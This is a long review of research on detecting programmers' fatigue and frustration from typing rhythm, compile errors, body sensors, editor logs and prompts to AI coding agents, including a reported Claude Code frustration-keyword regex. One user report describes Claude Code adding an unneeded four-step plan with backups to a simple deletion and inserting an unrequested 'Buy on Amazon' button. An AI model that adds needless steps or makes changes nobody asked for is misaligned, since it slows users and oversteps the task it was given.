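These computer-keyboard studies measure speed by the interval between two key presses, which equals dwell time plus flight time. Suppose that a tool has several weeks of one programmer's intervals, sorted by programming language and hour. One evening's log might look like this:

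| Time | Language | Average interval | Usual for that language and hour | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20:30 | Python | 232 ms | 230 ms | +2 ms |
| 21:30 | Python | 240 ms | 232 ms | +8 ms |
| 22:15 | SQL | 285 ms | 274 ms | +11 ms |
| 23:15 | SQL | 296 ms | 278 ms | +18 ms |

The interval grew by 64 ms over the evening. Of that, 48 ms is normal for this programmer, who types SQL more slowly than Python and always slows down a little towards midnight. The other 16 ms built up gradually, both before and after the change of language, as we would expect from fatigue. If it had instead appeared all at once at 22:15 and then stayed level, an unusually awkward SQL query would be a better explanation.

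Even so, the evidence is weak. With the standard deviation of 30 ms from the earlier example, the last difference gives a z-score of 0.6, and about 27% of ordinary windows would score higher. According to Research Features, Alan Smeaton's group at Dublin City University found that the same person's typing rhythm also changes from day to day. The group concentrates on common letter pairs such as "th" and "in", which reduces the influence of what people are typing.

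Comparing a programmer's typing only with their typing at the same hour on other nights can hide regular fatigue. If they are exhausted at 23:15 every night, the baseline for 23:15 comes from exhausted typing, and tonight looks normal. The tool should use the same-hour comparison to find out whether tonight is worse than other nights. To find out whether the programmer is tired at all, it should compare tonight with their best hours and allow for the normal daily rhythm in some other way.

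The tool also needs a record of which days the user was rested. Althoff and colleagues observed a six-day recovery, so a baseline from a single bad week might contain no rested typing. A coding tool's own log doesn't show how people slept, but they could report it, or the tool could use data from a wristband.

### Detecting one person's fatigue

Acien, Morales and colleagues (2022), in *Detection of Mental Fatigue in the General Population*, tested fatigue detection in individuals. They used recordings of 14 healthy people who had each typed for 15 minutes on four occasions, twice by day when they felt rested and twice at night moments after waking from deep sleep. This contrast made the fatigue labels unusually clear.

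Data from fourteen people is not enough to train a large neural network, so Acien and colleagues started with TypeNet, which Acien and other researchers had already trained to identify typists using data from 168,000 people. They left TypeNet unchanged and trained one extra layer to place a person's rested samples close together and far from the tired ones. They tested on each participant in turn, after training on the others.

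The detector, a neural network, compares two samples of 150 keystrokes from the same person and decides whether the person's state changed between them. Its sensitivity was 69% and its specificity 73%. Its area under the curve (AUC), the chance that it scores a changed pair higher than an unchanged one, was 72%. A random forest, a simpler method, did slightly better with more data, reaching an AUC of 78% from five minutes of typing. The detector separated the two states clearly for some participants but largely failed for others.

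Acien and colleagues also accumulated evidence over successive samples. A standard way to do this is the cumulative sum:

*S*ₙ = max(0, *S*ₙ₋₁ + *L*ₙ)

Here *L*ₙ is the logarithm of the ratio of the new sample's likelihood if the person is tired to its likelihood if they are rested. If each sample is twice as likely under fatigue, each adds 0.69, and the total passes a threshold of 2.5 at the fourth sample. A sample that is twice as likely under rest subtracts 0.69, but the total never drops below zero, so a long rested morning doesn't delay an alarm in the evening. The method suits fatigue because it responds to weak evidence that persists, while a single slow sample has little effect.

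In a simulation that joined rested samples to tired ones, the false alarm and missed detection rates were both 20%, with a detection delay of just over three samples. But the simulation estimated likelihoods from the same participant's other rested and tired samples, and a coding tool would have no tired samples until the user had labelled some. Four samples also amount to 600 keystrokes, or 15 prompts of 40 characters, which someone who mostly supervises an agent might take all evening to type.

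The researchers then applied the detector to everyday typing by 251 healthy volunteers. Average fatigue scores were lower in the morning and around midday than in the afternoon and overnight. This pattern is plausible, but nobody had recorded how tired the volunteers were, so the individual scores can't be checked.

Acien and colleagues cite a higher figure from Ulinskas and colleagues, who reported up to 91% accuracy with 53 people typing a fixed password. Acien and colleagues say the Ulinskas team assigned fatigue levels by time of day. A detector trained on such labels learns to tell morning typing from evening typing, which helps estimate fatigue only to the extent that everyone gets tired on the same schedule.

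### Working hours and session length

In the recordings of the 14 people, all the tired typing took place at night and all the rested typing by day. Timestamps alone would have classified every session correctly, which the typing did not. Evaluations of keystroke detectors should therefore include a comparison with a simpler rule based on the time of day. A study by Slooten and colleagues, cited by Acien and colleagues, found that keystroke features added nothing to sleep-related markers, but its labels came from subjective questionnaires, which may have hidden a real benefit.

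Timestamps are available even when there is little typing to analyse. In the session described at the start, the programmer was still working with the agent at 00:50. If their first recorded activity was at 08:30 the previous day, they had been up for at least 16 hours and 20 minutes, unless they had taken a nap. The trainee doctors' typing had slowed before that point. If it was at 15:00, the log shows only that the programmer had been up for at least 9 hours and 50 minutes, and they may have woken at 14:30 or at 06:00.

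The time of night when people type most slowly varies with their sleep habits. Among the search-engine users, those who normally slept early typed most slowly at about 04:00, while late sleepers did so between 06:00 and 07:00. A late sleeper working at 00:50 may therefore be hours away from their low point. Late-night logs may also over-represent people who cope well with late nights, because those who feel tired are more likely to stop working. Althoff and colleagues excluded typing after more than 16 hours awake partly because of this kind of selection.

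Session length is closer to time on task, but the two can differ widely. A five-hour agent session might include only 40 minutes of prompting and reading, with a break for dinner. A 20-minute session might follow eight hours of meetings that the coding tool didn't record. Claude Code can export seconds of keyboard activity, which measure typing time better than the gap between the first and last event but omit time spent reading.

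A change of task can relieve fatigue from long concentration, whereas sleepiness mainly requires sleep. Time spent working continuously is more relevant to this kind of fatigue, and hours awake are more relevant to sleepiness. A tool that combines the two measures into one "fatigue score" therefore loses information it would need to suggest a suitable remedy.

### Fatigue and worse code

Sarkar and Parnin (2017) surveyed 311 developers for *Characterizing and predicting mental fatigue during programming tasks*. Of these, 66% reported severe fatigue and 59% frequent fatigue, and they described less motivation and more trouble with mentally demanding work. The researchers also observed nine professionals and identified several measures that might help to detect fatigue: how long a developer stays focused, key press time, error rates and increases in software quality warnings. Because they observed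 only nine people, it is still unclear how accurate these measures are.

*Need for Sleep* (Fucci, Scanniello and colleagues, 2018) gives stronger evidence that sleep loss harms code. In this experiment, 45 final-year computer science students in Italy had 90 minutes to write a program that translates English into Pig Latin. Twenty-three had agreed to stay awake the night before. The researchers excluded eight of these 23 from the main analysis because reaction-time tests did not clearly confirm that they had gone without sleep.

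On average, the rested students' programs passed 29% of the hidden checks, and the sleepless students' programs passed 14%. The difference remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests and was almost as large with the eight excluded students included. But students had chosen their own group, so other differences between the groups may have contributed. Fucci and colleagues found similar average grades in both groups, which makes a large difference in ability less likely.

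An editor plug-in recorded the students' actions, some of which a coding tool might use to detect sleep loss. Sleepless students completed an average of 4.3 recognised development activities, such as writing a test and then the code to pass it, compared with 7.6 for rested students. The difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. In an unplanned analysis, a larger share of the sleepless students' actions fixed syntax mistakes. Six sleepless students and one rested student completed no recognised activity, so a detector that needs plenty of activity may have little data on the people who are struggling most.

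Fucci and colleagues knew which participants had stayed awake, so they did not have to infer it from typing. A detector would raise some false alarms, which would make the average drop in quality after an alarm smaller. If fatigue halves code quality but only one alarm in four is correct, average quality after an alarm will be about 12.5% lower than in rested work. A night without sleep is also much more severe than an ordinary late evening, which may reduce quality far less.

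To test whether fatigue alarms predict worse code, researchers would have to record the alarms during normal work and later count the defects in the code from each session. They would also need to compare tasks of similar difficulty. Hard problems make people type more slowly and produce more bugs, so a detector could appear to predict bad code even if no programmer in the study was tired.

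## Programmers' states in editor logs and body sensors

Programming can produce a record of failures that ordinary typing doesn't. A compiler or test suite checks the work many times an hour, and the editor can log what the programmer does after each failure. If frustration is a response to blocked progress, this record should be better evidence of it than a shift of a few milliseconds in typing rhythm.

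| What the editor records | Why it might indicate trouble | Other common causes |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated compile errors | The programmer can't get past an obstacle | Several small slips, corrected one at a time |
| Undo | An attempt failed | Comparing two versions of the code |
| Bursts of deletion | The programmer is discarding work | Tidying code that already works |
| Jumping between files | They are searching without success | Following a function through an unfamiliar program |
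| A long pause | They are stuck or too tired to go on | Reading, thinking or lunch |

Compile errors are the least ambiguous of these signals, because whether a given piece of code compiles doesn't depend on the programmer's habits. Researchers have also studied them the longest, mostly in students.

### Compile errors and the Error Quotient

In *Methods and Tools for Exploring Novice Compilation Behaviour*, Jadud (2006) followed first-year students at the University of Kent who were learning Java in BlueJ, an editor for beginners. Whenever a student compiled a program in a campus computer room, a logger saved the whole program and the compiler's output. It recorded more than 42,000 compilations in about 2,100 sessions.

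Students most often recompiled within ten seconds. They typically recompiled after only a few seconds when the program contained a syntax error, but often worked for minutes first when it was correct. A short gap between compilations is therefore a sign of trouble in this setting, whereas in typing studies the sign is usually slowness.

One of the weaker students, whom Jadud calls Neville, put a variable declaration above an opening brace instead of below it. The compiler reported a missing semicolon, which was misleading, and Neville spent the next half hour finding the real mistake. Jadud devised a score for sessions like this, the Error Quotient. One version gives each pair of consecutive compilations:

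- 0 points if either of them succeeded
- 8 points if both failed with different types of error
- 11 points if both failed with the same type of error

With *n* compilations and scores *s*, the result lies between 0 and 1:

Error Quotient = (*s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*ₙ₋₁) / (11 × (*n* − 1))

Here is the calculation for Neville's first five attempts to compile the faulty code:

| Attempt | Change since the last attempt | Error | Points |
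|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wrote the new code | Semicolon expected | |
| 2 | Added a semicolon | Semicolon expected | 11 |
| 3 | Added another, one place too early | Missing method body | 8 |
| 4 | None, after 67 seconds | Missing method body | 11 |
| 5 | Removed the second semicolon | Semicolon expected | 8 |

The total is 38 out of a possible 44, which gives an Error Quotient of 0.86. (Jadud analysed only sessions with at least seven compilations, so this fragment would be too short to count.)

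Suppose another student writes a page of code and forgets five semicolons. BlueJ displays only one syntax error at a time, so the student has to fix each one and recompile to see the next. The first five compilations fail with the same type of error, so the student scores 1.0, higher than Neville, although the student is making steady progress and may finish within a minute. Versions of the score that also compare the locations of errors and edits reduce this problem, because they can distinguish this student from Neville, who kept returning to the same few lines.

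The Error Quotient was meant to measure struggle with the language, and researchers have mostly tested it against grades. *Comparison of Three Programming Error Measures for Explaining Variability in CS1 Grades* (Švábenský, Pankiewicz and colleagues, 2024) compared it with two other error measures. It explained exam grades best but left most of the variation unexplained. Compile errors predicted grades on the first exam only. On the second, only runtime errors, which occur when a program compiles but fails while running, predicted grades. This suggests that syntax errors become less informative as students improve. For a professional, repeated test failures would probably be a better basis for such a score.

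Students can also struggle without being frustrated. Jadud cites Perkins and colleagues, who observed beginners making one small change after another and called them "tinkerers". They saw tinkering as partly a good sign, because a tinkerer still hopes to solve the problem. A hopeful student and a despairing one could therefore leave very similar compile logs.

### How well compile logs predicted frustration

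Rodrigo and Baker (2009), in *Coarse-grained detection of student frustration in an introductory programming course*, tested compile logs against frustration itself. They used four measures:

- the number of consecutive compilations with edits in the same place
- the number of consecutive compilations with the same error
- the average time between compilations
- the total number of errors

These measures could detect a student's average frustration across five lab exercises, but were less successful at detecting how the student's frustration changed from one lab to the next.

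This is a serious limitation for a coding tool that offers help, because the tool has to detect when a student is frustrated, and the evidence is better for identifying which students are often frustrated. Differences in ability may also explain much of the successful result, since weaker students probably make more errors and feel more frustrated in every lab. A detector could then predict students' average frustration well without detecting how anyone felt on a given day.

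Programmers' emotions can change within a single lab, so later detectors have used more detailed data. Gorson, Cunningham and colleagues (2022), in *Using Electrodermal Activity Measurements to Understand Student Emotions While Programming*, describe beginners' emotions as a roller coaster experienced in small moments. Leong (2015), in *Automatic detection of frustration of novice programmers from contextual and keystroke logs*, combined typing data with information about the exercise in a Java tutoring system. *Fine-grained detection of programming students’ frustration* adds mouse clicks and compares two kinds of probabilistic model. Both detection studies rely on a tutoring system that sets the exercise, so the program can identify what a student is trying to do, which a coding tool at work often can't.

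### Body sensors as a comparison

Sensors offer a way round some of these problems, because a body produces data even when nobody is typing. Researchers have mainly used four kinds:

- An electroencephalography (EEG) headset records electrical activity in the brain through the scalp.
- A skin conductance sensor responds to tiny changes in sweating, which increase with arousal.
- A heart sensor measures the intervals between beats. Their variability tends to fall under stress.
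- An eye tracker records where people look, for how long, and how often they blink.

Fritz, Begel and colleagues (2014), in *Using psycho-physiological measures to assess task difficulty in software development*, used an eye tracker, an EEG headset and a skin conductance sensor with 15 professional programmers. Their classifier distinguished easy tasks from difficult ones with precision and recall of about 65% for a programmer it had not been trained on. For a new task, precision was 84% and recall was 70%. Like typing detectors, the classifier worked better when it already had data on the person.

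Müller and Fritz (2015) studied emotions more closely related to frustration in *Stuck and frustrated or in flow and happy*. Their 17 participants each worked on two programming tasks while wearing three biometric sensors, and regularly rated their emotions and progress. The classifier distinguished positive from negative emotions in 71% of cases and high from low progress in 68%. People who felt they were making progress also tended to feel better, which supports looking for blocked progress in logs.

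*Recognizing developers' emotions while programming* (Girardi, Novielli and colleagues, 2020) confirmed the link between emotion and perceived progress. It also found that a wristband measuring skin conductance and heart activity was enough to recognise emotions, which is more practical than using an EEG headset.

The 71% success rate is for separating pleasant from unpleasant feelings, not for detecting frustration, which is one of several unpleasant states. Sensors don't always outperform ordinary computer data, as the simulated-office experiment at ETH Zurich showed. Participants in the three programming studies wrote code without modern AI assistants, so we need separate evidence about whether the same signals indicate the same states when programmers use these assistants.

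### Programming with and without ChatGPT

The most direct evidence comes from *Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception* (Burelli, Calefato et al., 2026), a crossover study of 60 computer science students, 34 in Bari and 26 in Copenhagen. Each student had 20 minutes for each of two Java tasks, one with ChatGPT in a window beside the editor and one without. The researchers varied the order of the conditions and the tasks. They described each task mainly in diagrams to discourage students from pasting the whole task into ChatGPT.

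All the students wore EEG equipment and sat in front of an eye tracker. Only those in Bari wore wristbands that measured skin conductance and heart activity. After each task, the students filled in the NASA-TLX questionnaire.

Two of ten physiological measures differed between the conditions. The ratio of theta to alpha waves in the EEG, which usually rises with mental effort, was lower with AI in the first task. Students blinked more often with AI in the second task, and people tend to blink less during demanding visual work. Burelli and colleagues interpret both results as signs that students put in less mental effort when ChatGPT did part of the work. Undergraduates and graduate students responded similarly.

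We can add up the coefficients in their statistical model to see how the theta/alpha ratio compared across all four situations:

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| First task | 0 (the reference) | −1.11 |
| Second task | −1.03 | −0.87 |

The ratio was high only among students doing their first task without ChatGPT. In the second task, it was about the same with and without ChatGPT. Moving on to a second task lowered the ratio almost as much as having ChatGPT did, so a detector that treated a low ratio as a sign of AI assistance, or of an easy task, would often be wrong. The difference in ChatGPT's effect between the two tasks was not statistically significant, so it is not firmly established.

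Comparisons within the first task also call for caution because they are between two groups of about 30 different students, and so don't have the usual benefit of a crossover design, which is that it compares people with themselves. The same is true of the blinking result in the second task. Individual differences were large, with AI use and task order together explaining only about 2% of the variation in the theta/alpha ratio.

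### Skin conductance and performance

The two conditions differed in how skin conductance related to performance, though average skin conductance did not differ significantly between them. Burelli and colleagues split the solutions into a better and a worse half, then looked at three-minute periods near the start, in the middle and at the end of each task.

Near the beginning of the task, students working without AI were more likely to be in the better-performing half if their overall skin conductance level was high, with each unit of increase associated with 15% higher odds. They were less likely to be in that half if they had large, sudden responses, with each unit associated with 11% lower odds. Steady alertness may have helped, while bursts of stress may have accompanied difficulty. With AI, neither measure was significantly related to performance. The result for the overall level recurred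 in the middle of the task.

In the final three minutes, however, larger and more frequent sudden responses went with worse performance, and the researchers found no significant difference between working with and without AI. For most of the task, therefore, skin conductance tracked performance only when programmers worked without AI, though not on every measure.

Blinking shows even more clearly the risk of reusing an old detector. In the middle of the task, frequent blinking was associated with better performance when students worked alone but worse performance when they used ChatGPT. A model that had learned this relation from students working alone would make systematically wrong predictions about students using ChatGPT.

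Burelli and colleagues suggest that AI weakened the relation between arousal and performance because students handed part of the mental effort to the model. Students' scores also probably depended less on their own state and more on ChatGPT's answers, which could be good or bad whether a student was calm or stressed.

Several features of the experiment limit how far we can generalise from it:

- The skin conductance results come from 34 students at one university.
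- The researchers tested many combinations of measure and period. They corrected for multiple tests within small groups of measures, not across the whole set.
- Nobody's solution compiled and passed the prepared tests, and everyone used the full 20 minutes. "Better" therefore means a higher score for partly correct code.
- The AI was GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, in a chat window. A current coding agent could write and test the code itself, leaving the student mainly to supervise.

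The experiment also did not test whether the sensors could detect frustration. Burelli and colleagues compared the NASA-TLX ratings with performance and found no significant relation between frustration ratings and performance in either condition. They have released the workload ratings and the data on key presses, mouse activity and ChatGPT use. Researchers could use these to test whether a typing-based frustration detector trained on the unassisted tasks still works on the assisted ones.

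### Heart activity after a Copilot suggestion

*How do Copilot Suggestions Impact Developers' Frustration and Productivity?* (Guglielmi, Arnoudova and colleagues, 2025) is a protocol for an experiment mainly about frustration. It sets out the hypotheses and methods before data collection. The researchers expected automatic suggestions to frustrate experts by interrupting them, but to reduce novices' frustration by helping them get past obstacles.

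The plan called for at least 32 developers, half of them novices, and up to 50 if possible. Each would extend two Java programs, one with GitHub Copilot's automatic suggestions on and one with them off. They could ask Copilot for help in both cases. A wristband would measure heart rate variability for 30 seconds before and after each interruption, and a plug-in would record the developer's actions in the editor.

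This timing is a strength of the design because it links a change in the body to a particular event, but it is difficult to achieve. Copilot can make several suggestions within 30 seconds, so the "before" period for one may include the reaction to another. Guglielmi and colleagues planned a second analysis that excludes such cases, but this would remove the moments when suggestions arrive fastest, which may be the most annoying.

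Their measure of frustration, heart rate variability, is more questionable because it also responds to mental effort, and reading a suggestion takes effort even when the suggestion is welcome. In the protocol, they treat it as an indicator of stress from interruptions and assume that this stress contributes to frustration. In the experiment by Burelli and colleagues, heart rate variability did not differ significantly between working with and without AI. The developers would also rate their own stress and frustration after each task, and those ratings could be used to check the wristband data.

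According to the protocol, 50 participants would give the experiment an 80% chance of detecting a 50% difference in productivity. The experiment could easily miss an effect half that size, so a non-significant result wouldn't show that suggestions are harmless.

### Two years of deletions

Editor logs cover far more people than laboratory experiments. In *Evolving with AI*, Sergeyuk, Huang and colleagues (2026) analysed 151.9 million events from 800 users of JetBrains code editors between October 2022 and October 2024. Half had used the company's AI assistant every month from April 2024 onwards, and the other half had never used it. The researchers added up each user's actions by month and estimated the trends:

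| Action | Monthly change, AI users | Monthly change, non-users |
|---|---|---|
| Characters typed | +587 | +75 |
| Deletions and undos | +102 | +7.6 |
| Pastes from outside the editor | +1 | +0.4 |
| Returns to the editor from another window | +6.4 | −7.6 |
| Debugging sessions started | No significant trend | −0.46 |

After two years, the average AI user was making roughly 2,300 more deletions a month than at the start, while the average non-user was making about 175 more. A detector that measured frustration by comparing deletions against a 2022 baseline would have classified the AI users as increasingly frustrated.

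AI users also added more deletions relative to their typing, about 17 for every 100 extra characters they typed, compared with about 10 for non-users, so dividing by the amount of typing wouldn't remove the trend. Sergeyuk and colleagues use deletions to measure code editing, not emotion. They suggest that developers may be refining AI suggestions, and cite a study of one coding assistant in which users later deleted 18% of the suggested code they had accepted. Trimming a suggestion to the useful part is a normal way to work with such a tool.

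The researchers also surveyed 62 developers who used AI; 71% were satisfied with their AI tools, and half thought they edited their code about as often as before. The logs came from other developers, so we can't match anyone's deletions to their opinions. But nothing in the survey suggests that a general rise in deletion reflects a rise in frustration.

The comparison does not prove that AI caused the difference. People who adopted the assistant were more active in the editor anyway, and some of the "non-users" may have used ChatGPT in a browser. Whatever the cause, a detector's baseline can go out of date while the programmer's feelings stay the same. A tool should therefore update the baseline regularly and start a new one when the programmer begins to use a different kind of assistant. The disadvantage is that if someone's frustration builds up over months, regular updates will gradually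 make it part of the baseline.

### When agents write the code

AI users in the JetBrains logs were typing more. Those logs end in October 2024, when assistants mainly completed code and answered questions in a chat. Coding agents differ because they can write whole files while the programmer types only a request.

Vella and Blincoe (2026), in *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, surveyed 95 software engineers in October 2024 and again six months later. 82% said they spent less time writing code when they used AI, and their work shifted towards checking. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, said in June 2026 that he had written no code by hand for about eight months, as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *The head of Claude Code hasn’t ‘written a line of code’*. He works at the company that makes the tool, so his habits are hardly typical, but they show how little typing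 a programmer's job can now involve.

A typing detector has much less data when a programmer delegates coding to an agent. If a programmer types 3,000 characters of code in an hour, that provides 20 samples of 150 keystrokes, the size Acien and colleagues used to detect fatigue. If the programmer instead sends an agent four requests of 60 characters, the hour provides only 240 keystrokes, or one sample and part of another. An average over 20 independent samples has less than a quarter of the random error of a single sample, so a signal that is faint in an hour of coding may be impossible to find in an hour of sending requests.

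The remaining keystrokes are also mostly for typing plain sentences, so a baseline from typing Python is little help in judging whether someone is typing them normally. People may also hand tasks to an agent when they are tired or stuck, in which case the code they still type will come disproportionately from times when they are alert and making progress.

Compile errors still occur, but the agent now causes most of them. If an agent fails the same test six times before finding a solution, an error score would be high even if the programmer was away from the computer, because it would measure the agent's difficulties. Repeated failures could still frustrate a programmer who was watching and waiting, so they remain relevant, but only alongside evidence that the programmer knew about them.

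Even the prompts in a log may come from a program rather than a person. According to Lichtenberg, Cherny said that another instance of Claude does the prompting in most Claude Code sessions, and that he sometimes manages hundreds of agents or more. Logs therefore have to record who or what sent each message. Otherwise, researchers could mistake a program that runs all night for a user who isn't tiring.

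Body sensors avoid the shortage of data, since a wristband records as much during an agent session as during typing. But the experiment with ChatGPT suggests that those measurements can relate differently to the work when AI does more of it. A detector for agent sessions would need to be trained on data from people supervising agents, whether it used editor logs or body sensors.

### What a long pause means

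Pauses were hard to interpret even before AI assistants, because programmers normally spent much of their time not typing. Sergeyuk and colleagues cite one study in which developers spent about 70% of their time understanding code, and another in which they interacted with the editor for only 25% of the time.

Programmers who work with AI have more reasons to pause in the editor. Burelli and colleagues cite research in which developers spent 22.4% of their time verifying an assistant's suggestions. They also describe an eye-tracking study by Tang and colleagues in which developers who knew that code came from AI performed better but had a higher workload. The extra effort went into checking the code, and checking may leave few traces in an editor log.

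Consider a programmer who sends a request to an agent at 23:05 and does nothing that the log records until 23:29. An analyst might see a 24-minute pause late in the evening and suspect exhaustion. If the agent didn't finish until 23:20, however, 15 of those minutes were waiting time. The programmer took nine minutes to respond, and that is the part worth explaining:

response time = user's next action − end of the agent's work

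The size of the agent's change helps somewhat in interpreting the pause. Nine minutes spent on a 270-line change is two seconds a line, which is quick for a careful review. Reading alone is a less likely explanation if the agent changed only four lines, but the programmer may have been working out whether those lines would break something elsewhere, which can take far longer than reading them.

Other records could rule out some explanations for a pause. Scrolling or opening related files suggests that the programmer was reviewing the change, and activity in another agent's session suggests that they were busy there. When there is no activity at all, it is hardest to tell whether the programmer is concentrating on a difficult line, is too tired to take it in, or has stopped for the night.

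## Detecting frustration in prompts and agent sessions

Programmers sometimes tell an agent that they are fed up, which gives messages an advantage over keystrokes as a source of evidence. A tool can search the messages for words associated with frustration or have a language model judge them. It can also ignore the wording and count actions such as stopping the agent or repeating a request.

### Searching for swear words

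On 31 March 2026, Anthropic accidentally released about 512,000 lines of Claude Code's source code. Alex Kim, an independent developer, published an analysis the same day, *The Claude Code Source Leak* (2026). The analysis describes a file named "userPromptKeywords.ts" that contains a regular expression (regex), a pattern that a program looks for in text.

Readers quoted the pattern in comments on Slashdot's *Claude Code Leak Reveals a 'Stealth' Mode for GenAI Code Contributions* (2026). It includes abbreviations such as "wtf" and "ffs", the words "horrible" and "awful", several insults, and phrases such as "so frustrating", "this sucks" and "damn it". The fragment `screw (this|you)` matches "screw this" or "screw you". The pattern matches only whole words, so "awfully" doesn't trigger it.

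We can try it on five invented prompts:

| Prompt | Match | Is the user frustrated? |
|---|---|---|
| "wtf, that's the wrong file again" | "wtf" | Yes |
| "This will need an awful lot of memory, so stream it" | "awful" | No |
| "Sorry to ask a fourth time, but I don't know what else to try" | None | Yes |
| "Verdammt, das geht immer noch nicht" | None | Yes |
| "Damn, the tests are failing again" | None | Yes |

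The German prompt means "Damn it, it still doesn't work", which would have matched in English. The last prompt does not match because the pattern requires "it" after "damn". The pattern finds one of the four frustrated users and raises one false alarm. These examples show the kinds of error, not how common they are. A Slashdot reader suggested another false alarm, "wtf! It is working!"

Hernandez Caralt, Sekulić and colleagues (2024), in *Stupid robot, I want to speak to a human!*, measured how often a keyword list misses frustration. They worked for a company whose automated system books appointments and routes callers. The system already searched for profanity, insults and words for negative emotions. Three annotators labelled 555 real conversations as frustrated or not. Every conversation the keywords flagged was frustrated, but they flagged only 1% of the frustrated conversations.

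The 100% precision is weak evidence of reliability because the rounded scores could reflect a single correct alarm. Callers were frustrated in about a third of the conversations, so one random alarm would have had about a one-in-three chance of being correct. Callers also used only about three words per turn, which left little room to swear. Programmers write longer messages and may swear more at a coding agent than at a receptionist, so the 1% recall may not apply to them. The result still shows that a keyword list can have perfect precision while missing nearly all frustrated users.

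### What happens after a match

Some posts about the leak claim that a match changes how Claude answers. In *Claude Knows When You're Mad*, Toji OpenClaw writes that a match leads to shorter, more direct responses with fewer apologies. The post includes the pattern but no code connecting it to the responses.

Kim disagrees, saying in an interview for Scientific American's *WTF, Anthropic’s Claude Code keeps track of every time you swear* that the signal does not change the model's behaviour and only helps the company see whether frustration rises or falls between releases. Tangermann's *Claude Leak Shows That Anthropic Is Tracking Users’ Vulgar Language* reports that another developer, Rahat Chowdhury, found that a match sets a value called "is_negative" to true in the analytics data. Boris Cherny replied that this is one of the signals Anthropic uses to judge whether people are having a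 good experience, and that the team displays it on a dashboard.

These accounts are consistent with each other, but the claim about tone has no comparable evidence. A user who swears may still get a different answer, because the language model receives the swear word with the rest of the prompt. People who noticed a change in tone could therefore have seen a real change but misidentified its cause.

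Chowdhury found one visible reaction, but only for Anthropic employees. When the program classifies an employee as frustrated, it displays a request to share the transcript.

Kim told Scientific American that a regex costs almost nothing to run, whereas checking every prompt with a language model would be expensive at Claude Code's scale. A crude regex may be good enough for comparing releases. If it catches one in twenty frustrated prompts both before and after an update, and false alarms are rare, a 30% rise in matches means a 30% rise in frustrated prompts. The comparison fails if the mix of users changes, for example if many more people start writing in German.

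A yes-or-no value also lets a company count angry prompts without collecting their text. But Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US advocacy group, told Scientific American that such signals can spread to other parts of a product in ways users neither expect nor agree to.

### Having a language model judge each message

A language model can take context into account, recognise polite complaints and read many languages. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, tested this approach on Cider Chat, a coding assistant that Google's developers use. Their data came from 372 developers, who sent about 36,000 messages in some 6,300 conversations over nine weeks. The procedure had five steps:

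1. Leave out the first message of each conversation, because the user has no answer to react to yet.
2. Have a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, place each remaining message in one of five categories, from extremely negative to extremely positive.
3. If the result is negative, have a model separate the user's own words from any pasted error log, and classify those words again.
4. Convert the categories to scores of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1.
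5. Average the scores over the conversation.

The third step is particularly important for coding tools because error logs are full of words such as "failed" and "fatal", which the model often misclassified as signs of the user's mood. Without this step, a programmer who calmly pastes a long log would appear very angry.

Averaging message scores across a conversation can hide a short outburst. A conversation with nine neutral messages (0) and one extremely negative one (−1) averages −0.1, and so does a conversation with eight neutral messages and two mild complaints (−0.5 each). A tool that looks for moments of frustration should keep the score for each message.

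About 7% of all messages were negative and 1% positive, while users clicked the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button for only 0.6%. Nam and colleagues checked a sample of messages by hand, and the model's label matched theirs in 75% of cases. Agreement was highest for negative messages, at 85%.

They also compared the labels with the users' own clicks. Users had rated about 200 answers, but most of those clicks had no positive or negative label to compare with. For the 32 messages that had both, the two were significantly related, with a correlation of about 0.5.

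Developers with more negative scores in the first four weeks were slightly less likely to use the assistant in the next four. The correlation was 0.15, and people stop using a tool for many reasons, including the end of a project.

### What the /insights command reports

Claude Code's /insights command gives users a report analyzing their recent sessions. rentierdigital's *I Let Claude Code Audit My Own 374 Sessions* describes one that covered 28 days and 3,163 messages. The report counted problems by category, including 73 cases of "wrong_approach", the largest count the user mentions, and 37 of "misunderstood_request". It also gave a satisfaction rate of 83%.

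The user's examples make the categories clearer. When the user asked Claude Code to delete a directory, it first produced a four-step plan with a dependency check and a backup strategy. In another session, it added a "Buy on Amazon" button to a page that people could reach only by scanning the packaging of a product they had already bought.

These labels help improve prompts, and the user made several changes because of them. For example, before deletions and other small tasks, the user now tells Claude Code exactly what it may change. But the labels are poor evidence of frustration. According to rentierdigital, none of the 73 sessions felt wrong at the time, and a person who notices a problem only in a report weeks later was probably not frustrated by it.

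The report also counts an unfinished session as friction whether the user got stuck and gave up or ended it deliberately. A user who notices a mistake after fifteen messages and ends the session to start a clean one is making a sensible decision.

Errors that inflate the satisfaction rate are just as possible, so this doesn't justify rentierdigital's view that the 83% is a minimum. A dissatisfied user may type "ok" and repair the code by hand, and nothing in the conversation would lower the rate.

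Parallel work also makes sessions harder to interpret. In the same report, the user sent 35% of messages while other sessions were running. When a session seems to end in silence, the user may have turned to another one. The user can often remember what happened, but a manager could not tell from the same figures.

Friction is also too common to use as a signal of frustration. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) found some friction in 49.7% of about 250,000 conversations with Claude. Its definition includes clarification loops and failed attempts, and one category covers difficulties that the user and Claude resolved.

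### Agreement with observers and with users

A language model can agree well with people who read a conversation and still be wrong about the user's opinion. Studies differ in whether they tested the model's agreement with readers or its accuracy about the user's opinion.

In the appointment-booking study, GPT-4o did far better than the keywords when it judged whole conversations. It found 96% of the conversations the annotators considered frustrated, and 74% of its flags were correct. *Decoding Human-LLM Collaboration in Coding* (2025) had a DeepSeek model score satisfaction in coding conversations on a five-point scale. The model's scores agreed with the researchers' own review in over 87% of cases.

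Other studies used feedback from the users themselves. *How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (Chen, Malhotra and colleagues, 2025) studied OpenHands, an open-source coding agent that asks for a rating of one to five stars whenever it stops work. *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used conversations in Chinese about recipes, gifts, travel and learning a skill, in which 90 users had rated each reply. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (Saito, Numaya and colleagues, 2026) used ChatGPT conversations in which users had marked the replies that dissatisfied them.

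| Study | Who judged | Data | Result for language models | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez Caralt and colleagues | Annotators | 555 conversations | 96% sensitivity, 74% of alarms correct | 46% sensitivity, 78% of alarms correct |
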